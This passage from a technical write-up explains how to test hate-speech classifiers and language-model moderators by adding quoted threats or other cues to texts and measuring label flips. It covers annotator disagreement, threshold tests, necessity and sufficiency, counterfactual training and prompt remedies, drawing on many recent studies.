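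For implicit dehumanisation, the models also misclassified some counter-speech. One such post repeats the claim that poor people live off hard-working Americans, then dismisses it with a sarcastic "yeah, right". The study gives examples of these errors but does not report how often they occurred.

### What annotator disagreement does to a flip rate

People often disagree about whether a post is dehumanising. For explicit dehumanisation in English, agreement among the annotators was 0.393 on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

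α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

About 40% of the posts were dehumanising by majority vote. If individual annotators chose the label at about the same rate, two of them would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of posts. An alpha of 0.393 then means they actually disagreed on about 29%. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so roughly 44% of the posts had a split vote.

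The control edit shows whether hostile words influence the classifier, because it compares the classifier's answers before and after the edit. But a changed answer is an error only if the gold label stays the same. If annotators were already divided over the original text, an added threat may persuade some of them that it is dehumanising, in which case the classifier's change would match theirs.

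The experimenter can measure this by having people label both versions. Separate groups should label the original, the edited text and the control, so that nobody recognises a pair. If individual labels differ from those for the original in 29% of pairs with the control and 35% with the threat, the threat has changed some human judgements too. A classifier with an excess flip rate of 6 points would then be no more sensitive to the threat than the annotators.

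Starting from texts with unanimous labels reduces the problem, and some forms of dehumanisation produce far more of them than others:

| Form of dehumanisation | Agreement, English | Agreement, German |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an animal | 0.577 | 0.702 |
| Comparison with a disease | 0.459 | 0.468 |
| Description as subhuman | 0.275 | 0.358 |
| Description as unintelligent | 0.392 | 0.693 |
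| Description as irrational | 0.124 | 0.165 |
| Description as interchangeable | 0.102 | 0.142 |

Animal comparisons are the safest choice for a first test. Testing claims that a group is irrational would require many more annotators per text, and most of the pairs would probably still have to be discarded.

Assenmacher and colleagues chose posts that already resembled dehumanisation, so annotators were more likely to disagree about them than about ordinary posts. Training annotators better may not remove this disagreement, since three of the researchers, before discussing their differences, agreed with each other about as often as the crowd workers did.

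### Studies that rate several kinds of hostility

Several studies from 2026 assess dehumanisation alongside other kinds of hostility. *xList-Hate* has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including separate ones about dehumanisation and violence. A small decision tree combines the answers into a single hate label. Such a checklist would suit the injection test well because adding a threat should change the answer about violence but not the one about dehumanisation.

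*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) applied six separate labels, including dehumanisation, negative evaluation and the portrayal of a group as a threat, to 2.86 million posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Two trained annotators agreed well on dehumanisation, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.823. GPT-5 had preselected posts that were likely to be clear positive or negative cases, so this result doesn't contradict the much lower agreement in Assenmacher's data.

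The team then tested Qwen3-14B on 100 posts per label. For dehumanisation, it found 30 of the 33 dehumanising posts (recall 0.909) and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 67 (precision 0.714). Its precision was lower than its recall for all six labels, so it over-predicted every label, not just dehumanisation. The study doesn't report how many of the 12 posts expressed threats or dislike, which would be the most useful detail here.

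Some evidence suggests that Qwen didn't give every hostile post all six labels. Gerard and colleagues measured how well each label predicted another once the other four were known. Two pairs accounted for 72% of this predictive information. One was drawing a boundary between "us" and "them" and portraying a group as a threat. The other was portraying a group as a threat and calling for action against it. Every pair involving dehumanisation falls within the remaining 28%. Their definition of dehumanisation is broad, though. Its example is the claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets, which doesn't compare anyone to an animal.

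In a study with more recent models, people sometimes called hostility dehumanising more readily than models did. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer ten questions about social media comments that people had already rated. The questions covered topics including insults, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and hate speech.

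Sachdeva and Boudol used a statistical model that separates the hatefulness of a comment from the strictness of the rater. It predicts the odds that a rater picks one answer over the next less hateful one:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − μ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of agreeing with the question, α the rater's general strictness and τ_k the threshold for that answer. The last term, μ, measures whether a rater is stricter on one question than its general strictness would predict.

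All nine models generally rated comments as more hateful than the median human rater did. This tendency was especially strong on the question of whether a comment was hate speech. On dehumanisation, however, the models generally gave lower ratings than their other answers would predict.

One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Of the human raters, 65.2% called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The comment is hostile, but as Sachdeva and Boudol describe it, it doesn't compare the immigrant to anything non-human. They suggest that the models interpret the more severe questions literally. They picked this comment because people and models disagreed so much about it, so it isn't typical. Still, it shows that human labels for dehumanisation can also reflect a comment's hostility, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to do the same.

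These models seem to behave very differently from those in Saffari's study, which called almost any hateful post dehumanising. This may be partly because they are newer. The prompts also differ, since Sachdeva and Boudol's main prompt gave comparison with an animal as an example of dehumanisation, while Saffari's simplest prompt left the term undefined. Asking several questions at once is a less likely explanation. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked each question separately, most models were about as strict as before, although this result combines all ten questions.

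Reversing the order of the questions made Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. But the reversed prompt also left out the example of an animal comparison, so the order may not be the only cause of the change in dehumanisation ratings. An injection test should use the same question order and prompt wording for the original text, the edited text and the control.

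## Deciding what a flip shows about the model

If a classifier flips far more often after a quoted threat than after a harmless addition of the same size, the threat is changing its predictions, but the reason is less clear. The classifier may rely on violent wording or apply a broader definition of hate than the tester does. Its operator may have set a low threshold to avoid missing hate, or the gold label may be wrong. Each explanation needs a different fix, and further tests can help tell them apart.

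| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The gold label is wrong | New annotators relabel the edited texts without seeing the predictions | They call the flipped texts hateful more often than the others |
| The classifier's definition is broader | Add the tester's definition to the prompt, and try personal abuse in mild words | The definition stops the flips, and without it the classifier flags the mild abuse |
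| The threshold is cautious | Raise the threshold, then count false alarms and hateful texts caught | Most false alarms disappear, but the classifier still catches most of the hate |
| The classifier relies on the cue | Replace the cue and keep the rest, then keep the cue and replace the rest | The "hateful" label goes when the cue goes, and stays when the cue stays |

More than one explanation can be true of the same classifier, and even of the same flip.

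### A wrong gold label

The gold label should be checked first because the other tests assume it is correct. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier's predictions differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts from the HateXplain dataset. Two researchers read those posts and found problems with 335 of the labels (56.1%). Some posts labelled "normal", for example, insulted people because of their identity. But the researchers reviewed only the apparent errors, which may have made them too ready to accept the classifier's predictions. They also could not tell whether bad labels were just as common among the posts where the prediction matched the label.

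A fairer check has new annotators label a mix of flipped and unflipped texts without seeing the model's predictions. In the earlier hypothetical test, 76 of 190 harmless texts flipped after the experimenter added a quoted threat. Suppose the new annotators reject or dispute the label of 10 of the 76 flipped texts and 3 of the other 114. Without those 13 texts, the flip rate falls from 40.0% to 37.3% (66 of 177), so bad labels explain little of the effect.

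A majority label can also hide disagreement. If two of three annotators call a text harmless, a classifier that agrees with the third is marked wrong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that a BERT model was right on about 80% of HateXplain posts where the annotators agreed, but on only about 58% where they disagreed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), which tested sexism detection on 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, also found more errors on contested texts. An experimenter can recalculate the excess flip rate using only texts with unanimous labels. If the rate stays about the same, disputed labels don't explain it.

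### A broader definition of hate

Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech and found 14 elements across them, but no single definition included all 14. Under a definition that counts every vicious remark as hate, a classifier would be right to flag "I'll kill my brother if he's late".

The audit that Wang and Song ran in September 2026 suggests that current language models do use a broad definition. They tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck, where the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Models that make so few errors should rarely all be wrong about the same text. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be

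E = Σ nⱼ × e₁ⱼ × e₂ⱼ × e₃ⱼ × e₄ⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of texts in functional test j, and e₁ⱼ to e₄ⱼ are the four models' error rates on that test. For example, if each model got a random 20% of 65 texts wrong, the expected number of texts that all four got wrong would be only 0.1.

For HateCheck as a whole, chance predicts about 2.7 shared errors (E). The models shared 26, which is 9.5 times as many (interval 5.7 to 15.8), and 24 of those were on abuse of individuals or other unprotected targets. Wang and Song conclude that the models' definition of hate is broader than HateCheck's. That is plausible, but the same errors would occur if all four models were just reacting to insulting words. "You are human garbage" is personal abuse in hostile words, so an error on it fits either explanation.

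Pairs like this one could:

> Nobody in this office would notice if you never came back, Tom.

> I want to murder this vile, disgusting printer.

Neither sentence is hateful by HateCheck's definition. A classifier with a broad definition should flag only the remark to Tom, and one that relies on hostile words should flag only the complaint about the printer.

Testers can also add their own definition to the prompt, but the result is harder to interpret. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on datasets of toxic and hateful text. Definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them, and 20.8% of the errors made with over 90% confidence. A model that still flips after the tester adds a definition may therefore still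 be using its own definition.

If the flips stop when the prompt includes a new definition, the definition may only have made the model flag fewer texts overall. Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave models definitions from the wrong datasets. Narrow definitions made the models flag too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so the mismatch could not be detected from it. The tester should check that the model still catches hateful texts with the new definition.

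Bazaid and Zubiaga found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged many comments about gender, such as religious advice on modesty, as sexist. Including the annotators' definition of sexism in the prompt reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

### Swapping the group's name

When Wang and Song changed only the group named in 325 hateful HateCheck templates, the prediction flipped on 0.9% of them for MiniMax, 2.2% for GLM, 6.2% for DeepSeek and 10.5% for Hy4. Every version is hateful under HateCheck's definition, so the predictions of a model that follows it should not flip.

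Hy4, the model with the 8.3-point gap for women, also missed statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same statements about other groups. Wang and Song tested whether Hy4's definition was the cause by adding HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. The gap for women fell to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance, while the gap for immigrants grew to 6.7 points.

HateCheck's definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's explanations mentioned this omission when it missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, so the omission probably caused these errors. The omission can't explain the errors about women, because the definition lists sex.

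This experiment used only templates that name one of the seven groups, so it didn't show whether a definition would correct the 24 shared errors on abuse of unprotected targets.

### Whether a trained classifier follows its dataset's definition

A fine-tuned classifier has no prompt to which a tester could add a definition. It should have learned the definition that its annotators used, but it may not have. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DEFVERIFY*, check this in three steps:

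1. They break the dataset's definition into parts, such as which groups it protects, whether these include dominant groups such as men, and whether it covers stereotypes or incitement to violence.
2. They relabel HateCheck's texts to match that definition and measure the classifier's accuracy on each part. Because HateCheck's sentences are simple, they expect at least 80%.
3. If accuracy is low, they search the training data for related keywords to see whether it has too few examples or inconsistent labels.

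They trained two kinds of classifier on each of six datasets. For most of the datasets, the classifiers failed on something that that dataset's definition of hate explicitly covers. For example, one definition included men as possible targets, but the classifiers often missed hate against them. Of the 528 training texts that mentioned men, only 120 were labelled "hateful".

Classifiers trained on the dataset by Vidgen and colleagues performed best, but they flagged attacks on white people as hateful, even though the dataset's definition of hate excludes such attacks. Of the training texts containing the word "white", many of which express white superiority, 746 were labelled hateful and 394 were not. The classifiers may have learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

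This matters for a flip test because the tester must choose which definition sets the gold label. If a classifier flips when someone adds an attack on white people, its new label fits HateCheck's definition but not the one used for its training data. The keyword counts suggest a cause but don't prove it, since a word can be common in hateful training texts without affecting the classifier. Khurana and colleagues describe the search as a starting point.

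### A cautious threshold

A platform may set a low threshold, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. The control edit accounts for part of the threshold's effect, because harmless additions also flip the label more often. But with a low threshold, even a small rise in the score after an added threat can flip the label.

The tester can move the threshold and see how the classifier's labels change for both harmless and hateful texts. The best hateful texts for this contain the same threat as the harmless ones but approve of it, for example by ending with "had the right idea" instead of "did a vile thing". The table compares two invented classifiers.

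| Threshold | A flags condemned threats | A catches approved threats | B flags condemned threats | B catches approved threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 99% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 97% | 31% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 94% | 22% | 55% |

At a threshold of 0.3, classifiers A and B look the same. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes nearly all of A's false alarms while missing little additional hate, so A's scores do separate condemnation from approval, and its operator had just set a cautious threshold. B gives similar scores to both kinds of text, so every increase in its threshold lets through much more real hate.

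*How AI Fails* (2025) uses a similar method to compare toxicity scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. It plots the share of harmless posts that the model flags at each threshold. The share was higher for African American English at every threshold, so the choice of threshold didn't create the difference.

A prompted model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust. The tester can instead ask it for a rating, or repeat the test with instructions that range from "flag only clear cases" to "flag anything doubtful".

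### Necessity and sufficiency

If the other explanations fail, the classifier probably relies on the cue, but this reliance can take different forms. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure it in two ways. A word is necessary if replacing it removes the "hateful" label. It is sufficient if putting it into a text that the classifier considers harmless makes the label "hateful". For a word w and texts x similar to the one under study,

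N = P(f(x with w replaced) = "not hateful", given that x contains w and f(x) = "hateful")

S = P(f(x with w put in) = "hateful", given that x lacks w and f(x) = "not hateful")

In "I hate [GROUP]", the name of the group should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because merely naming a group isn't hateful. In practice, the calculation goes like this:

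1. Start with a text that the classifier labels hateful, such as "I hate [GROUP]".
2. To estimate necessity, remove the group's name, sometimes along with other words, and have a language model fill the gap. One result might be "I hate surprises". Count how often the "hateful" label disappears.
3. To estimate sufficiency, keep the group's name and replace other words, as in "I met [GROUP]". Count how often the "hateful" label stays.
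4. Repeat this until each word has about 100 variants. Give more weight to variants that isolate the word, meaning those that replace little else when estimating necessity and those that keep little else when estimating sufficiency.

Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model only on harmless text. Otherwise it might have put an insult next to the group's name, and the classifier would have been right to flag the result. The name would then have seemed sufficient to trigger the flag, even though the insult caused it.

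They calculated both measures for six BERT classifiers, using openly hateful HateCheck texts about women and Muslims. One classifier was trained to detect hate using the same collection of tweets as BERT-F. For this classifier, the words "women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity (0.82 and 0.89) but very different sufficiency (0.29 and 0.81). It wrongly flagged 2% of neutral or positive statements about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

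Low necessity went with a different error. A classifier trained to detect abuse in the same tweets had necessity scores of only 0.54 and 0.65, so it often kept its label when the group's name was removed. It flagged 72% of HateCheck's abuse of individuals and 37% of its abuse of objects. Flagging abuse of individuals is correct for an abuse classifier, because abuse doesn't require a protected target, but flagging complaints about objects such as cauliflower and cocktails is an error.

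A single importance score can miss these differences. SHAP gave the word "Muslims" nearly the same average score in two of the classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), but the first flagged 78% of harmless statements about Muslims and the second flagged 22%. Their sufficiency scores differed more, at 0.82 and 0.41.

The injection test is itself a test of sufficiency, because the flip rate among correct harmless originals estimates S for the whole injected element. It provides no estimate of necessity in hateful text, where the classifier might recognise the hate even without the threat. The two measures together give a fuller diagnosis:

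| | High sufficiency | Low sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High necessity** | The cue decides the label almost alone | The cue matters only in combination, for example with a group's name |
| **Low necessity** | The cue is enough, but so are other words in the text | The label depends mostly on something else |

The replacement text is sometimes clumsy, especially when the language model has to fill several gaps, and a classifier may react to the odd wording. A replacement can also change the gold label. If a tester keeps a quoted threat but replaces the words that condemn it, the new text may be hateful. People therefore need to check a sample of the new texts.

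A classifier can also rely on a cue that doesn't cause most of its errors. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that all eleven language models they compared flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive terms. But about half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no such terms. Offensive terms are rare in harmless comments, appearing in only 1,381 of 30,000 in one of the three datasets, so even a low error rate on the rest produces many false alarms. Adding a short phrase that suggested a topic also changed how often the models flagged harmless comments, so a classifier can treat the subject of a text as a cue.

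### What a model's stated reasons can show

It seems easier to ask the model why it chose a label. Wang and Song did this for every text and compared the answers within each template. They looked at templates where a model missed the hateful statement about women but caught the same statement about another group. A program then searched the reasons for phrases that refer to a protected group or characteristic, and for phrases that deny the text targets a group or describe the text as personal.

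When Hy4 missed a statement about women, 73% of its reasons denied that the statement targeted a group or called it personal, compared with 4% for the same statements about other groups. In 22 of 30 templates, Hy4 gave one of these reasons for the statement about women but cited protected status when the statement was about another group. The same contrast appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and 0 of 2 for MiniMax. Adding HateCheck's definition didn't remove the contrast.

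The standards stated in these models' reasons differ for the same sentence, which matters to moderators who read them, but the reasons don't show what caused the labels. Some of the contrast follows from the labels alone, because a "non-hateful" label needs a reason that fits it, and the obvious one is that the text doesn't attack a group. The requested output also put the label before the reason, so the reason may only justify a label that was already chosen. Confusion about whether a text targets an individual also can't explain all of Hy4's errors, because it missed a statement that called women in general sickening.

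Wang and Song accept that a model's stated reasons often differ from the process that produced its answer, and treat them only as the model's stated standard. Wang and colleagues found such reasons even less useful for understanding false alarms. When they asked GPT why "Can you read?" was toxic, it replied that the writer probably meant to belittle someone's intelligence. But their prompt had already called the comment toxic, so the reply was almost bound to justify that label.

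*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for unstated influences on a model's decisions by finding concepts that affect them and dropping any that appear in more than about 30% of the model's stated reasons. A tester can also check a stated reason directly by changing what it refers to. If the stated reason for flagging a quoted threat is that the text "targets a group", the tester can replace the group with "the neighbours". If the model still flags the text, the stated reason wasn't the full cause.

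### Why the test also needs hateful texts

A low flip rate can be as misleading as a high one. SiftNinja, the commercial service that labelled nearly everything "not hateful", got 79.8% of HateCheck's quoted denouncements right, compared with 15.6% for Perspective API. On this test alone, SiftNinja would seem much better than Perspective API at telling a quotation from an attack.

| HateCheck test | Gold label | Labelled "hateful" by SiftNinja |
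|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion about a group | hateful | 7.9% |
| Very negative description of a group | hateful | 0.0% |
| Explicit dehumanisation | hateful | 10.0% |
| Hate quoted and denounced | not hateful | 20.2% |

SiftNinja flagged text denouncing hate more often than text openly expressing it. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the service rated hate as "mild", "bad", "severe" or absent, and Röttger and colleagues already counted "mild" as hateful. They warn that doing well on one of their tests shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness. An experimenter who adds threats to harmless texts should therefore also report how much real hate the classifier catches, including hate without slurs or threats.

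*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests whether classifiers still detect hostility when the usual cues are missing. It compares 4,745 overtly hateful posts with three softer versions of each that express the hostility as a reasonable-sounding argument. One version names the target group, another refers to it only indirectly, and the third also disguises the hostility. The table shows the average share of texts that each type of system labelled hateful.

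| Systems | Overt hate | Soft, group named | Soft, group indirect | Soft, hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three BERT-type classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Three safety models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Four open language models | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| All twelve systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

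GPT-5 mini did best on the most disguised texts, but it caught only 49.8% of them, compared with 91.6% of the overt hate. The small version of Llama Guard 3 fell from 71.2% on overt hate to 0.6% on the most disguised texts. Qwen3Guard was an exception, because it flagged a larger share of the texts with an indirect reference to the group (70.8%) than of the overt hate (57.9%).

This roughly tests whether overt cues are necessary, since the rewrites remove the slurs and threats but keep the hostility. The large drops suggest that many systems need those cues to recognise hate, but they overstate the problem. In a sample of 500 cases, at least two of three annotators found a hostile message in 85% of the soft texts that named the group, 76% of those that referred to it indirectly and 64% of the most disguised. A perfect classifier would therefore not have flagged all of them. Su and colleagues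 also kept only overt posts that most of 11 detectors flagged. Several of those detectors were among the 12 systems they tested, which raises the scores for overt hate. The soft texts also differ from the originals in much more than their cues, and there was no control rewrite that kept the slurs and threats.

The main test contains only hateful texts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%, just as a system that flagged nothing would on a test of only harmless texts. In a smaller comparison, Su and colleagues added non-hateful texts with a similar structure. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 95.1% on HateCheck to 72.6% in this comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 94.6% to 62.3%, and that of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fell from 92.8% to 55.1%.

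Su and colleagues attribute the misses to a failure to follow the argument. When they added the text's unstated premise about the group, the share of the most disguised texts that Alibaba's small Qwen3 model detected rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. The model may have followed the argument once it had the missing step, or it may have reacted only to the added sentence, since saying outright that a group harms the community is itself overtly hostile. Adding the same premise to a text that quotes and rejects it would help separate these explanations.

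## Reducing flips and testing again

Developers can try to reduce flips by retraining a classifier, changing a language model's instructions or splitting its judgement into several questions. Any of these may simply make the classifier flag fewer texts of every kind, so testers have to check each remedy on both hateful and harmless texts.

### Training on edited pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training texts to the training data, usually with edits that change the label. Suppose 90 hateful and 10 harmless training posts contain [SLUR]. If an editor rewrites a copy of each post to reverse its label but keeps the slur, the data will contain 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts with [SLUR], and the word will no longer predict the label.

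The benefit depends on which words the editor changes. If an editor changes "I hate [GROUP]" to "I hate Mondays", both versions contain "hate", but only the hateful one names the group. A classifier may then learn that the name itself is a sign of hate.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found signs of this problem. They trained some BERT models on original posts alone and others on a mixture of originals and edits. Edits made up about half of the mixture for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The table shows how error rates changed when the training data included edits.

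| Task and test texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, posts that name a group | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck texts about women | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

Training on the edits helped the models detect more hate and sexism in all four tests, but in three tests the models also flagged more harmless texts. The exception was hate detection on HateCheck, where the models stopped making some false alarms on positive statements such as "I absolutely adore [GROUP]". More than half of the hate speech edits changed words that express feelings. Röttger and colleagues wrote some of HateCheck's harmless texts in the same way, so HateCheck may overstate how well a classifier trained on these edits performs.

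The team also compared types of edit and found that models trained on edits to group names or gendered words produced the most false alarms on HateCheck. Mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced the false alarms without lowering F1.

This suggests that a developer who wants fewer flips on quoted threats should write pairs that keep the threat and the group's name and change only the writer's stance, for example from "did a vile thing" to "had the right idea." The study didn't test such pairs separately or measure flip rates, so their benefit is still a guess.

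In their 2023 comparison of human and automatic edits, Sen and colleagues gave RoBERTa models equal amounts of training data and tested them on datasets not used in training. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average result and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. Edits from two weaker models helped less, probably because many failed to reverse the label, so the classifier learned from wrong labels.

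Human edits can have this problem too. Wang and Song tested four current models on reviews that editors had turned from negative to positive. All four misclassified the same 83 reviews (6.8%), and the explanations the models generated mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm. Developers should therefore have people relabel edited training texts, just as experimenters do for test texts.

*CoBA* (2025) goes beyond edits that reverse the label and proposes edits that weaken several misleading cues at once. A developer could apply the same idea to hate classifiers by adding threats to harmless training posts, worded so that the post condemns them, and keeping the label "not hateful".

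### Editing the text when the classifier runs

Developers who can't retrain a model can edit its input instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create a version of the text for each possible value of a cue and average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σ w(c) × M(x with the cue set to c)

Here M is the model's predicted probability and the weights w(c) add up to 1. If the weights don't depend on which cue the original text contained, neither does the average.

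One of their experiments closely resembles an injection test. Six open language models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct after the researchers added an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", that was usually wrong. The team measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without the remedy, the average AUC was 0.113, so the models mostly followed the opinion. Averaging over the three possible opinions raised it to 0.609. In a second task, distinguishing lawyers' biographies from paralegals', averaging over the subject's gender raised AUC only from 0.762 to 0.792.

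The method assumes that changing the cue never changes the correct answer. An opinion about a solution meets that condition, but a threat often doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives these scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Text | Score with "hurt" | Score with "help" | Average | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted threat that the writer condemns | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | not hateful |
| Quoted threat that the writer approves | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.48 | hateful |

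Averaging corrects the classifier's prediction on the first text but makes it miss the hate in the second, because replacing "hurt" with "help" makes that text harmless. The method is safer for additions that rarely affect the label, such as a swear word about the weather.

### Training on the test suite

HateCheck's texts have labels, so a developer could train on them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, did this to find out how far the gains would carry over to kinds of text left out of that training. They trained BERT on the same two tweet collections that Röttger and colleagues used, then trained it further on part of HateCheck. Each experiment held out a different kind of text and compared accuracy on it before and after the extra training.

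| Held out | Accuracy on the held-out texts |
|---|---|
| A random selection of texts | Rose greatly |
| All texts about one group | Rose significantly |
| One whole functional test | Rose significantly, but less than for groups |
| A whole class of related tests | Didn't change significantly |

HateCheck's 29 functional tests fall into 11 classes. The counter-speech class, for example, contains denouncements that quote hate and denouncements that only refer to it. Training a classifier on one type may help it with the other, but the results suggest that training on the remaining ten classes would not help with either.

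The first row of the table is weak evidence of real improvement. The researchers put a random half of the texts into training, and most templates appear in seven versions that differ only in the group named. For any held-out version, the chance that at least one of the other six is in the training half is about

1 − (1/2)⁶ = 98.4%

The classifier has therefore nearly always trained on the same sentence about another group, with the same label, so it can do well by memorizing the template.

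Training on HateCheck also made the models significantly worse at classifying real tweets. Although the suite is meant to reveal reliance on surface cues, training on it can teach a classifier new ones. In HateCheck, texts with spaces between the letters are always hateful, because they imitate attempts to evade moderation. After training, the probability one model assigned to the correct label for a plea for a scholarship written this way fell from 98% to 1%. There was a similar drop for a non-hateful tweet with violent wording, probably because HateCheck's tests of threatening language contain only hateful texts.

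Some real hate also went undetected. One model's probability for the correct label on a tweet with a homophobic slur fell from 98% to 0.2%. Another model's probability for the correct label on a hateful tweet about men rose from 21% to 98%. HateCheck has no texts about men, so that model had learned something beyond the templates.

Training on ordinary posts instead gives mixed results. *SEAHateCheck* trained nine open language models on social media posts and ran functional tests in eight languages. F1 rose in 51 of the 72 model-language pairs. Google's Gemma improved from 74.5 to 86.2 on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 on Mandarin. The study suggests that the training posts lacked the disguised spellings in the Mandarin tests, and recommends adding counter-speech to future training data. Developers who retrain a multilingual classifier should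 therefore retest it in every language.

### Changing the instructions

Prompts are much easier to change than training data. The simplest change is to add a definition of hate, but this doesn't reliably help. Melis and colleagues tried 18 definitions with three small models on HateCheck. The table compares each model's macro-F1 without a definition to its best macro-F1 with one.

| Model | No definition | Best of 18 definitions |
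|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.3 |

Even the best definition made Llama worse. The gains for the other two models are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of 18 results on the same texts favours results that were good by chance. A developer should choose the wording on one set of texts and measure the gain on another.

Some wording did reduce both kinds of error. With a definition that mentioned implicit hate, Mistral's error rate on harmless texts that resemble hate fell from 34.8% to 28.4%, and it also missed slightly fewer hateful texts with altered spelling. Telling Mistral what doesn't count as hate reduced the false alarms further, but made it miss more of those hateful texts.

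Teaching models the difference between use and mention has worked best so far. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples of use and mention, and told the model to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech that GPT-4 flagged as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hate it caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. The explanation alone reduced the share of counter-speech flagged to 5.4%, and the examples alone reduced it to 5.0%. Each lowered the share of hate caught by about one point or less.

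This is a good tradeoff, and GPT-3.5-turbo showed a similar pattern. But both models are old, and the expert replies seldom quote hate word for word. An instruction about intent can also make a model too lenient, as it did when GPT-5.2 missed about two thirds of the harmful comments in one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets.

Other prompt changes have also had mixed results. Adding HateCheck's definition made one of Wang and Song's models miss more hate against immigrants. Adding examples helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with dehumanisation, and adding a policy statement helped ShieldGemma with reclaimed slurs, but much of each gain was equivalent to using a stricter threshold. To check whether a new version does more than that, a developer can raise the old version's threshold until it flags as few harmless texts as the new one, then compare how much hate each version catches.

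### Splitting the judgement into questions

A prompt that asks only "Is this hateful?" leaves the model to decide how much a slur, a threat or the writer's attitude should count. *xList-Hate* separates these judgements:

1. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the text, each in a separate prompt with a short explanation and examples. None of them asks whether the text is hate speech.
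2. The questions cover protected targets, derogatory content, slurs or stereotypes, dehumanisation, scapegoating, calls for exclusion, threats, incitement to violence, whether the speaker endorses the message, and whether members of the group would feel attacked.
3. A small decision tree, trained on labelled posts, combines the ten answers into one label.

The question about endorsement should help most with quoted hate, because a text containing a slur that the speaker doesn't endorse can follow a different branch of the tree. In the published example, a song lyric with slurs and violence followed that branch and was labeled "not hateful", although the dataset's annotators had labeled it hateful.

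The study compared the checklist with a direct question, using eight models and five datasets. AUC was higher with the checklist in 37 of the 40 comparisons. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck and from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain. The checklist did slightly worse in the other three comparisons, which involved two Llama models, one with only a billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its decision tree was trained on labelled posts, while the direct prompt included no examples.

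Fine-tuning the same models usually worked better than the checklist on posts from the dataset used for training. On other datasets, the result depended on where the training posts came from:

| Training dataset | Models for which the checklist did better on other datasets |
|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection from several platforms | 0 of 8 |
| HateXplain | 5 of 8 |
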